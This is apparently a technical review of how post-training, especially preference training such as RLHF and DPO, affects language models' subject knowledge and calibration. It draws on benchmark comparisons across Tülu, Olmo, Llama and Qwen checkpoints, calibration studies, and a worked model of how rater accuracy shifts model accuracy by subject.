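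The "Knowledge" category is not a much better measure of what a model remembers. Only two of its four parts, the "miscellaneous" and "global facts" sections of the exam collection MMLU, mainly test this. In another part, the model counts the objects in a list, and in the fourth, MCTest, it answers questions about a short story supplied with them. The published tables give one figure for the whole category, so a model that had forgotten no facts could still score badly by miscounting.

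Two other categories contain most of what people usually mean by subject knowledge. Liberal arts covers 19 MMLU subjects, including law, history and economics. Science and technology covers 24 more, including professional medicine, plus GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama gained more items than it lost in these categories. Qwen gained in science and technology and lost less than a point in liberal arts. These results are more relevant for someone worried about legal or medical questions, and they are fairly reassuring.

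The category scores are still averages. Science and technology combines clinical knowledge and anatomy with computer security, accounting and marketing, so a gain in computing could hide a fall in medicine.

The researchers grouped tests that showed similar trends in forgetting and improvement, which also exaggerates the contrast between categories. This grouping is reasonable for summarizing the data, but a list of subjects fixed in advance would probably have shown a milder pattern.

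### Is preference training to blame?

Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain losses of 15% to 25%. Harmon and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that seems to have changed very little during its additional training. Compared with its starting point, it lost 0.7% of items in Culture and 2.5% in Knowledge. A base model might vary more than this, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

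Prompting is a more serious concern, because only the base models saw solved examples. In the sports task, such examples can show that a sentence counts as plausible if the action belongs to the athlete's sport, however unlikely the event. Without examples, an assistant has to guess what "plausible" means, or what makes two films alike in the film task. The base models may therefore have had an advantage in Culture unrelated to how much they knew.

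On MMLU, the bias may instead favour the assistants, which reasoned step by step before answering, while the base models had to answer directly. This probably helped the assistants in maths and science and could have hidden real losses there. Together, the two biases would tend to produce the observed pattern of falls in Culture and gains in science. But they can't fully explain it, because both assistants improved in Logic, which also consists mostly of BIG-Bench Hard tasks with solved examples for the base models.

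Some of the paper's other models lost marks because their answers were in the wrong form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct appeared to lose 21.4% of all items, more than twice as many as most of the models in its group. The researchers read its answers and found that it often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. This is a real defect, but it is different from forgetting a subject such as history.

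The best reason to doubt that preference training caused the Culture and Knowledge losses is that models without any preference training have them too. DeepSeek made its "R1 Distill" models by supervised fine-tuning alone, on answers written by its reasoning model R1. Two of them started from the same base models as the assistants in the table:

| Base model | Trained version | Culture lost (%) | Knowledge lost (%) | Science and technology lost (%) |
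|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's assistant | 25.3 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Distill | 29.0 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba's assistant | 15.2 | 15.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 Distill | 18.8 | 15.3 | 2.4 |

The trained versions had much the same losses, although different companies trained them with different data and methods. All of them went through supervised fine-tuning, and all were compared with a base model that was given solved examples. Either of these could account for the losses. Preference training could also have contributed in the two assistants, but the figures can be explained without it.

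It is also doubtful that the drops in Knowledge scores reflect knowledge that was actually lost. Harmon and colleagues tested the s1.1 models, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning the Qwen2.5 assistants on a small set of worked reasoning examples. At 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.4% on the Knowledge items after correction for guessing, the assistant 61.3% and s1.1 71.2%. At 7 billion, the scores were 58.4%, 52.5% and 59.3%. At 14 billion, s1.1 recovered only part of the loss, scoring 69.0%, compared with 57.9% for the assistant and 76.9% for the base model.

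A little training on reasoning is unlikely to have taught the models so many missing facts. Either it made existing knowledge easier to elicit or it improved their counting and reading, which the category also tests. Accuracy on culture did not recover in the same way. The 32B model fell from 78.9% to 62.1% with instruction tuning, then to 56.7% in s1.1.

### Scores on either side of the preference stage

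Isolating the effect of preference training requires checkpoints from before and after it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its open models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) give scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Olmo models are either "Think" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, or "Instruct" models, which answer directly.

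Of the tests, MMLU and PopQA are especially useful here. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. PopQA has short factual questions, without answer choices, about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The prompts differed between the two model families, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | MMLU: SFT | DPO | Finished | PopQA: SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
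| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |

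DPO raised MMLU scores by two to four points in five of the seven models and left them unchanged in the two Think models. PopQA scores rose by four or five points in every Olmo model. In Tülu 3, they barely changed at 8B and 405B and fell by 2.3 points at 70B.

Most of these changes are too large to be variation between runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 0.16 points for PopQA and 0.22 for MMLU. If PopQA was about as stable under Tülu's prompts, its drop at 70B is probably real. That is the only clear drop in either column at the preference stage.

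Results on other tests were mixed. DPO raised Tülu 3's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 10.5 points at 8B but lowered it by 3.5 at 405B. On DROP, the reading test on which InstructGPT had done badly, the 8B model gained 1.2 points and the 70B model lost 3.1. Among the tests that Lambert and colleagues report at all three sizes, only the safety tests showed a drop at every size, by 5.9, 5.4 and 2.2 points. If DPO consistently harmed particular kinds of knowledge, one would expect scores on at least one knowledge test to fall at every size too, but none did.

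The 7B Instruct model's PopQA score rose from 16.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 20.7 after DPO, then fell to 14.1 after the last stage, which used verifiable rewards. A tester without the DPO checkpoint would see only the overall drop and could wrongly blame DPO.

It's unclear whether either change had much to do with knowledge. Olmo's PopQA scores are based on exact-match recall, which counts a reply as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Preference training often makes replies longer, and a longer reply that mentions several names is more likely to include the right one. The prompts for Tülu 3 models included three or 15 solved examples, which limits this effect, and those models' PopQA scores didn't rise.

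A test of longer answers supports the suspicion that the models changed how they answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) took the same three checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and counted the claims in their writing that reference sources supported. The DPO version made more supported claims than the fine-tuned version but also refused to answer more often. The final stage, which sharply lowered the PopQA score, raised the share of supported claims. A model that had become less likely to state doubtful facts could do worse on PopQA and better on the longer answers without having lost any knowledge.

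*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2, the previous generation, recalled information given earlier in the prompt, rather than knowledge from pretraining. The 7B base model failed 194 times out of 400. Failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after the final stage, so nearly all the improvement came before preference training.

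In the same paper, an Olmo 3 model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51% during 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems, although the information apparently remained in the model. The accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity, showed no detectable trend. The researchers caution that this does not prove the information stayed constant.

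### What the stage-by-stage scores could miss

The Tülu and Olmo results don't rule out a decline in some subjects, because the main results give only one MMLU score for each checkpoint. If all 57 subjects have equal weight, a 20-point drop in one of them lowers that score by only 0.35 points. The checkpoints are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could count the items lost and gained in each subject, which would be a much better test than anything in the two reports.

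There is also a selection effect. Lambert and colleagues used MMLU and PopQA, among other tests, to guide development. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues compared nine hand-made mixtures of preference data with a random one and chose the final mixture by its results. A model whose MMLU score fell sharply would probably not have been released. Losses may be larger in models from developers who pay less attention to these tests, and in subjects the tests don't cover.

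Finally, the Olmo preference data differ greatly from human judgments. Many pairs consist of an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B. Training always favours the large model's answer, which is presumably correct more often. Knowledge scores unsurprisingly improve, but we can learn little from this about what happens when raters choose the answer that reads better.

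Ettinger and colleagues tried the same examples in supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Fine-tuning the Think model further on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made its performance worse. Performance improved when they used that reasoning as the preferred half of a pair, with something worse as the other half.

### Smaller experiments

Papers that compare preference-training methods often include a few general tests for side effects, and most find little change on average. According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting*, Fernando and colleagues (2024) found that running supervised fine-tuning and DPO in sequence caused a loss of about 2% on MMLU. Harmon and colleagues classify this level of forgetting as low, and the level in several of the fine-tuning studies in the same survey as high.

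*LSC-DPO* (2026) applied a modified form of DPO to two model families and tested them on MMLU and five other sets of questions, covering science, common sense, truthfulness and school maths. It found no consistent decline from the fine-tuned starting point. The effects varied with the task and the model family, and school maths did not decline in either family. Scores that rise in one model and fall in another are roughly what one would expect if there were no general effect, but subject-specific damage that depended on the details of each model would look the same.

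In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the change in accuracy after preference training depended on the model and the version of DPO. The models learned new facts through continued pretraining, followed by preference training meant to make them favour factually correct answers. The paper compared ordinary DPO with a version meant to stop the model from learning style instead of facts. Qwen3 8B averaged 67.3% on six general tests before the preference stage, 68.2% after ordinary DPO and 67.5% after the new version. A small model in Google's Gemma 4 family averaged about 53.6% before, 53.9% after ordinary DPO and 51.5% after the new version.

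On MMLU alone, the Gemma model's score rose from 52.8% to 53.2% with ordinary DPO but fell to 49.8% with the new version. Both versions started from the same point, so the three-point fall has little to do with preference training in general. It occurred with one method on one model, and the same method slightly raised Qwen3's MMLU score.

The test format probably distorted another of the paper's scores. Without the chat format normally used with assistants, the original Gemma 4 assistant scored 29.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it scored 52.8% after continued pretraining. The paper sensibly leaves the 29.0% out of its comparison and measures the preference stage against the checkpoint from just before that stage.

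### Uneven effects across languages

In the recent evidence, the largest drop after preference training is across languages rather than subjects. *CapTrack* (2026) tested several abilities after models were trained further in a specific field with either instruction fine-tuning or DPO. Its results for law include models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

The models kept most of their stored knowledge under DPO. Instruction fine-tuning reduced the knowledge score by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of lower scores on maths and programming tests. Llama's reasoning score also fell less under DPO (1.2%) than under instruction fine-tuning (8.2%). Like the Tülu and Olmo results, these figures show little damage at the preference stage. They also directly compare preference training with supervised training on material from the same field.

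"Multilingual robustness", the paper's measure of how well abilities hold up in other languages, fell much further, by about 9% under DPO and as much as 29.4% under instruction fine-tuning. Instruction fine-tuning was again more harmful, but here DPO also did noticeable damage. A developer who tested only the DPO model's stored knowledge and reasoning could easily have missed that damage.

One guess is that when nearly all the training answers are in one language, nothing in the training signal preserves accuracy in the others, so the weights that handle them can drift. The result comes from training in one specialized field and may not apply to a general assistant. The 9% is an average, so it could reflect a similar fall in every language, or almost no change in French and a severe loss in Swahili. A developer would need a separate score for each language to find out which.

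## How confidence goes wrong by subject

Preference training can also make a model's confidence less reliable without changing its accuracy. If its confidence in its pharmacology answers rises but its accuracy doesn't, a pharmacist who double-checks only the low-confidence answers will miss more mistakes.

Most studies of how confidence goes wrong by subject measure either token probabilities (the probability the model gives each option) or stated confidence (the figure it writes when asked). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users normally see only the text. They also checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older or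 smaller models.

### Token probabilities before and after training

The best-known result is for GPT-4. OpenAI took the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, sorted them into bins, and compared the probabilities in each bin with the share of options that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

The second figure probably understates the problem, because the plots include all four options, not just the one the model chose. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to its chosen option and 3.3% to each of the others, and the chosen option is right 70% of the time. The gap for the chosen option is 20 points. If the remaining correct answers are spread evenly, each of the other options is right 10% of the time, a gap of 6.7 points. The average over all four is 10 points, half the gap for the answer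 a user would see. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 7.4 points could mean a gap of about 15 points on its chosen answers. As with GPT-4's exam scores, the comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found a similar fault in an RLHF assistant built at Anthropic, and a cheap repair for it. They adjusted the temperature, a number $T$ that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities:

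$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 flatten the model's probabilities. With two options and $T = 2.5$, a confidence of 99% falls to 86%, and 90% falls to 71%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top choices and accuracy do not change. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the assistant's calibration on three tests.

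The formula for the ideal preference-trained model suggests when this should work. Suppose the reward simply favours answers that the model already thought likely, so that $r = c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for some constant $c$. Then $\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,c/\beta}$, and the new model is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1 + c/\beta}.$$

A temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ exactly reverses training that has sharpened every probability in the same way. But if the reward favours one wrong answer in medicine and the right answer in history, no temperature will restore the old probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

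Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute most of the loss of calibration to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on example answers, then applied RLHF, and measured ECE during training on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, filling in names in Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and repeated passes through the data made it worse still. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of examples written by an OpenAI model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca model did not make calibration significantly worse.

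This doesn't show that RLHF is harmless to calibration in general. Zhu and colleagues ran it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA had kept the damage small in their fine-tuning experiments, so it may also have protected the model during RLHF. The RLHF run also started from a model that fine-tuning had already made less well calibrated.

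*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) started with the same LLaMA-7B and found that fine-tuning helped. It measured calibration error on MMLU as the mean squared gap between the model's calibration plot and a perfect one. Fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples reduced this error from 0.0212 to 0.0081, which means the typical gap fell from roughly 15 percentage points to 9. RLHF reduced the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when applied to the original LLaMA, but raised it from 0.0081 to 0.0102 when applied to the fine-tuned model.

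The improvement is hard to interpret because RLHF on the original LLaMA did not significantly raise the reward, which it was meant to do. Developers normally start from a fine-tuned model, and in that case calibration got slightly worse. Mukobi and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model another way. They sampled several answers, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it with a KL penalty. This produced a higher reward than RLHF and cut the calibration error to 0.0050, so learning from a reward model need not harm calibration.

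*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also finds significant overconfidence after DPO, in a Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, and reduces it with further fine-tuning. The paper argues that overconfidence gets harder to reduce as developers fine-tune a model for better performance, because the model can reach a point where it can no longer be well calibrated. For such models, it adds a penalty on ECE to the training objective.

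In these studies, post-training often worsens token calibration, but not always. The results differ on which stage is responsible. The fine-tuning data, the training method and the starting model all seem to matter.

### Stated confidence after training for reasoning

Preference training can also inflate stated confidence, since some reward models give higher scores to confident wording whether or not the answer is right. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which usually rewards answers that a program can check, seems to have the opposite effect.

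Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked models to reason, answer and state their confidence. They compared three kinds of model from the Qwen2.5 family: Alibaba's general "instruct" assistants, DeepSeek's R1 Distill models, and distilled models trained further with reinforcement learning on programming or maths. The table gives the ECE of their stated confidence.

| Test | 14B: instruct | Distilled | With RL | 32B: instruct | Distilled | With RL |
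|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, contest maths | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| LiveBench, logic puzzles | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.222 | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
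| FreshQA, current facts | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the error on all six tests at both sizes, including tests very different from the programming or maths used in training. The distilled models, however, are far better calibrated than the instruct models in maths, science and logic but worse on both sets of factual questions. A developer who averaged the six results would see a large improvement and could miss the decline on factual questions.

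The factual comparison is a little unfair to the reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for the factual questions that a model attempted, and the instruct models declined far more questions. At 32B, the instruct model declined 2,492, the distilled model 76 and the model trained with reinforcement learning 63. If the instruct model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, its ECE leaves out the cases where the others were most overconfident. Users would still notice the difference, because a model that used to decline a question now answers it.

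A model's ECE can also fall because its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the 14B model's average confidence on AIME barely changed during reinforcement learning, from 81% to 80%, and its calibration improved because its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 57.7%. The 32B model's accuracy on the same test fell from 65.7% to 51.3%, but its average confidence fell further, from about 90% to 70%.

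A stage of this kind often follows preference training but is not itself preference training. A finished model could be about as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model it came from even if preference training harmed its calibration, because the last stage could have repaired the damage. That repair might be greater in maths and science than in factual knowledge.

### How errors cancel in an average

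Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions in medicine and history, always with 80% confidence. It is right 70% of the time in medicine and 90% in history. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so its pooled ECE is zero. Yet it is overconfident by ten percentage points in medicine and underconfident by ten in history.

No single temperature can fix this. If each question has two options, the model needs a temperature of 1.64 to lower its confidence to 70% in medicine, and 0.63 to raise it to 90% in history. Any one temperature gives the same confidence in both subjects, so the two errors add up to at least 20 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment worked on three tests, which suggests that their model was overconfident by a similar amount in all of them. The adjustment could still have left errors like these in individual subjects within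 a test.

Preference training could create this pattern without changing average accuracy or pooled ECE. This would happen if the model had been right 80% of the time in both subjects before training, with the same 80% confidence. Pooled ECE can even improve while calibration gets worse in both subjects. For example, a model that is overconfident by two points in each subject has a pooled ECE of 0.02. If training makes it overconfident by eight points in medicine and underconfident by eight in history, and its confidence is still equal in the two subjects, pooled ECE drops to zero.

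If every subject uses the same bins, the gap in each pooled bin is a weighted average of the subjects' gaps, so positive and negative gaps cancel. The pooled ECE therefore cannot be larger than the weighted average of the subjects' own ECEs, and is usually smaller.

### Uneven calibration without preference training

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, looked for this pattern in real models. In one example, a model had an ECE of 0.02 over five subjects combined, but a higher ECE in each subject alone. The highest was in virology, at about 0.07, which is 250% above the combined figure. They then tested LLaMA-65B, a base model, on all 57 MMLU subjects and found that its ECE for the whole test was lower than for most individual subjects.

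Some of this is unavoidable, because of both cancellation and chance. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so random variation adds to it, most of all when there are few questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 70% confidence. Seven should be right, but often five or nine are, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 11 points. With 1,400 answers, it is about one point. Many MMLU subjects have little more than 100 questions to divide among all the bins, so chance alone could produce errors as large as the one in virology. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make their MMLU curves jagged, but they report the same pattern on XNLI, a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another.

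Better evidence comes from their attempt to repair the problem. If the differences between subjects were all noise, knowing the subject of a new question would not help to correct the model's confidence. Their method works out roughly what the subject is from a few questions, without needing the answers. It has five steps:

1. Take a large set of questions with known answers, sorted by subject, and record the language model's answer and confidence for each.
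2. Create 20,000 artificial slices by mixing subjects in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
3. For each slice, use the known answers to calculate a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers above each level of confidence. A value of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5 means that 80% of the answers with more than 50% confidence are right.
4. Train a second, smaller model to predict this curve from 20 of the slice's questions, without their answers. The training penalizes it five times as heavily for setting the curve too high as for setting it too low.
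5. Give the trained model 20 unlabelled questions from a new slice. It returns a precision curve, which can then correct the original model's confidence on that slice.

A precision curve and the number of answers above each threshold are enough to recover ordinary calibration. Suppose 60 answers have confidence above 0.5, and 80% of them (48) are right. Of those 60, 20 have confidence above 0.8, and 95% of them (19) are right. The 40 answers between the two thresholds therefore include 29 right ones, an accuracy of 72.5%. If the model's average confidence in those 40 was 65%, it was underconfident by 7.5 points.

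The researchers tested the method on 2,000 new slices, using LLaMA-65B and Google's PaLM 2-Large. The table gives the ECE of token probabilities after each kind of repair.

| Repair | PaLM 2, XNLI | PaLM 2, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| A temperature for each slice, from 20 questions with answers | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
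| Few-shot recalibration | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.074 |

A single temperature barely helped PaLM 2 and helped LLaMA only a little, as expected from the medicine and history example. Fitting a separate temperature to 20 answered questions from a slice did more harm than good, because 20 questions are too few to estimate the slice's accuracy well. The new method did better than either without any answers from the slice. It had learned from thousands of other slices how the model tends to perform on similar questions.

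Li and colleagues also used the curves to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers should be right. On MMLU, the threshold met this target for PaLM 2 in 85% of slices, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all subjects together. Much of the gain came from caution, since a threshold that is too high usually meets the target but withholds more correct answers. When they trained the second model with equal penalties for errors in both directions, the success rate was only 68%. The lower ECEs are therefore better evidence than the success rates that calibration differs by subject.

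These differences between subjects already existed in LLaMA-65B, before any preference training. If a finished assistant is overconfident in virology and underconfident in history, both faults may come from its base model. Finding out whether preference training added to them requires comparing each subject before and after that stage. Li and colleagues left RLHF models to future work.

Subjects are also only one way to divide up questions, and other methods search for miscalibrated regions without any subject labels.

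### Hard subjects and easy ones

A subject's difficulty may matter more than its content. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average but were only 79% accurate. They were overconfident on the difficult sets of questions, including logic problems from the law school entry test, and tended to be underconfident on the easier ones, such as school science questions. Psychologists have long known of the same "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

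To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within one, five, ten or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers used life tables to find the correct probability. On the hardest version, within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the correct probability was 9.6%. On the easier versions, they moved towards underconfidence. Since the topic stayed the same, difficulty alone could produce both overconfidence and underconfidence.

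The size of this effect varied greatly between models. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where a value near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older, smaller Anthropic model, scored 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

For a model like Claude Haiku 3, any change in accuracy on a subject also changes calibration on that subject. If preference training lowers accuracy in medicine by five points and the model's confidence stays the same, its overconfidence in medicine rises by five points. A tester who looked only at calibration might think the training had raised the model's confidence, when it had lowered its accuracy. Reports should therefore give average confidence and accuracy as separate figures for each subject.

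It is less clear that difficulty has the same effect on token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. But calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the comparison could have missed a pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones.

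### Evidence that the subject hardly matters

One recent study suggests that the choice of model matters far more than the topic. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop planning to sell online. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their measure of bias, called skew, is

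$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big).$$

The scenarios came from six domains: academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. Differences between models explained 35.3% of the variation in skew, compared with 24.2% for scenarios and only 3.7% for domains. In an appendix that uses slightly more data, the shares for models and domains are 38.6% and 1.4%. If calibration followed the same pattern, a developer could probably check a model's overall bias and worry less about differences between subjects.

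Skew measures whether a model's two probabilities are consistent, not whether they are calibrated, because these scenarios have no right answer. It equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. A model that gives every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing has a skew of zero, even if half of them fail. A model that gives both outcomes a 60% chance has a skew of +20, which the paper would count as optimism, though it seems closer to a tendency to rate as likely whichever outcome the question mentions.

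The domains also differ from exam subjects. Predicting whether someone will keep up an exercise routine takes little medical knowledge, so similar results for health habits and business are weak evidence about pharmacology and contract law.

The 3.7% also covers only differences that all the models share. If one model had a high skew in health and another had a low one, the two would tend to cancel in the domain averages. The paper's results by domain show little sign of uneven bias within individual models either, at least on this measure. GPT-5.4-mini's skew does range from +9.4 in academic scenarios to +19.9 in health, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's is −5.8 in academic scenarios and −10.2 in health. But the gaps between a model's highest and lowest domains run from about five to ten points across the six models in this comparison, and chance alone would typically produce gaps of five to nine,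 because each domain has only ten scenarios and skew varies so much between them.

In the same study, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the chat versions built from them and found that post-training can change stated probabilities a great deal. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. For example, Qwen3 8B went from +16.1 to +2.1, and Llama 3.1 8B went from +1.9 to +21.9. The Llama figure is less certain because about 40% of the base model's replies were not in a usable format. These shifts reflect post-training as a whole, and the paper does not break them down by domain.

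Zhu and colleagues offer some further evidence against uneven damage. As training continued in their LLaMA experiments, calibration generally moved in the same direction on ordinary text, Wikipedia facts and MMLU. This is a coarse test, though, because it covers only three broad tasks and the MMLU figure combines all 57 subjects.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures calibration in each subject both before and after preference training. The damage to calibration that some of them found may therefore have been similar in every subject or much worse in a few.

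Anyone could measure this with the public Tülu and Olmo checkpoints. MMLU's questions have subject labels, and a single run can record both the chosen letter and its probability. A second run could ask for stated confidence. The main obstacle is the small number of questions per subject. At 80% accuracy, a subject with 100 questions gives a standard error of about four points for overconfidence, so the test would reliably detect only large changes. For medicine, a tester could combine MMLU's medical subjects, provided they chose the grouping before seeing the results.

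## First suspected cause: raters who cannot check the answer

A rater without medical training can tell which of two answers about a drug is clearer, but may not know which is right. The same person could probably spot a mistake in a recipe. If raters can check answers about cooking but not about medicine, preference training might make a model better at cooking and worse at medicine, and an average score across subjects would hide the change.

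### How the raters' accuracy changes the model's

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and raters who compare them pick the right one with probability $q$. In the Bradley-Terry model, $q = \sigma(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})$. Turning this around gives the gap between the two rewards:

$$r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \mathrm{logit}(q).$$

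The logit of a probability is also known as its log-odds. The ideal preference-trained model multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Dividing the right answer's new probability by the wrong answer's cancels the rescaling, so if $p$ is the probability that the model answers correctly,

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{\beta}\right).$$

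Taking logarithms and putting in the reward gap gives

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\mathrm{logit}(q)}{\beta}.$$

If a model is right 70% of the time, its odds of being right are 7 to 3. When $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by the square of the raters' odds. Raters who are right 90% of the time have odds of 9 to 1, so the model's odds grow 81-fold, to 189 to 1, and its accuracy rises to about 99%. The table shows the results for raters with other accuracies and for weaker and stronger KL penalties.

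| Raters pick the right answer | Accuracy before | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | over 99.9% | 99% | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 70% | 4% | 51% | 66% |
| 35% | 70% | 0.5% | 40% | 63% |

The same training can therefore help one subject and harm another. Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy in both history and medicine, and raters are right 90% of the time in history and 35% in medicine. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the model's accuracy rises to 99% in history and falls to 40% in medicine. Its average on a test with equal numbers of questions in each subject is still 70%.

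In this model, raters who cannot tell which answer is right and choose at random leave accuracy unchanged at 70%. Accuracy falls only if raters choose the wrong answer more often than the right one, which requires the wrong answers to look better.

A multiple-choice test could miss the early stages of the damage. If the tester counts only the model's most probable answer, the score doesn't change when the right answer's probability falls from 70% to 51%, because that answer still ranks first. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the right answer stops ranking first only when $q$ drops below about 40%. Before that, the damage would show up in the model's confidence or in answers sampled at random.

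### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation makes four assumptions that are false in practice: the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, training reaches the optimum, the answers differ only in correctness, and $q$ is the same for every question in a subject.

Imperfect training is the least troubling complication, since a model that stops short of the optimum has usually still moved toward it. An imperfect reward model is a bigger problem because it can make mistakes that the raters did not, and these may also vary by subject.

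Answers also differ in style, and raters often have nothing else to judge by. If a model is right 70% of the time and raters compare two of its answers at random, 58% of the pairs will be both right or both wrong. The reward model can learn only about tone, length and layout from the choices in those pairs.

A subject can look safe when it isn't. Suppose raters know nothing about a subject but pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and the longer answer is right on half the questions. Overall, they pick the right answer 50% of the time, which looks harmless in the table. But $q$ is 80% on half the questions and 20% on the other half. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the model's accuracy starts at 70% on both halves, then rises to 97% on the first and falls to 13% on the second, for an average of 55%. The harm still comes from wrong answers that look better, but a single figure for the whole subject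 doesn't show this.

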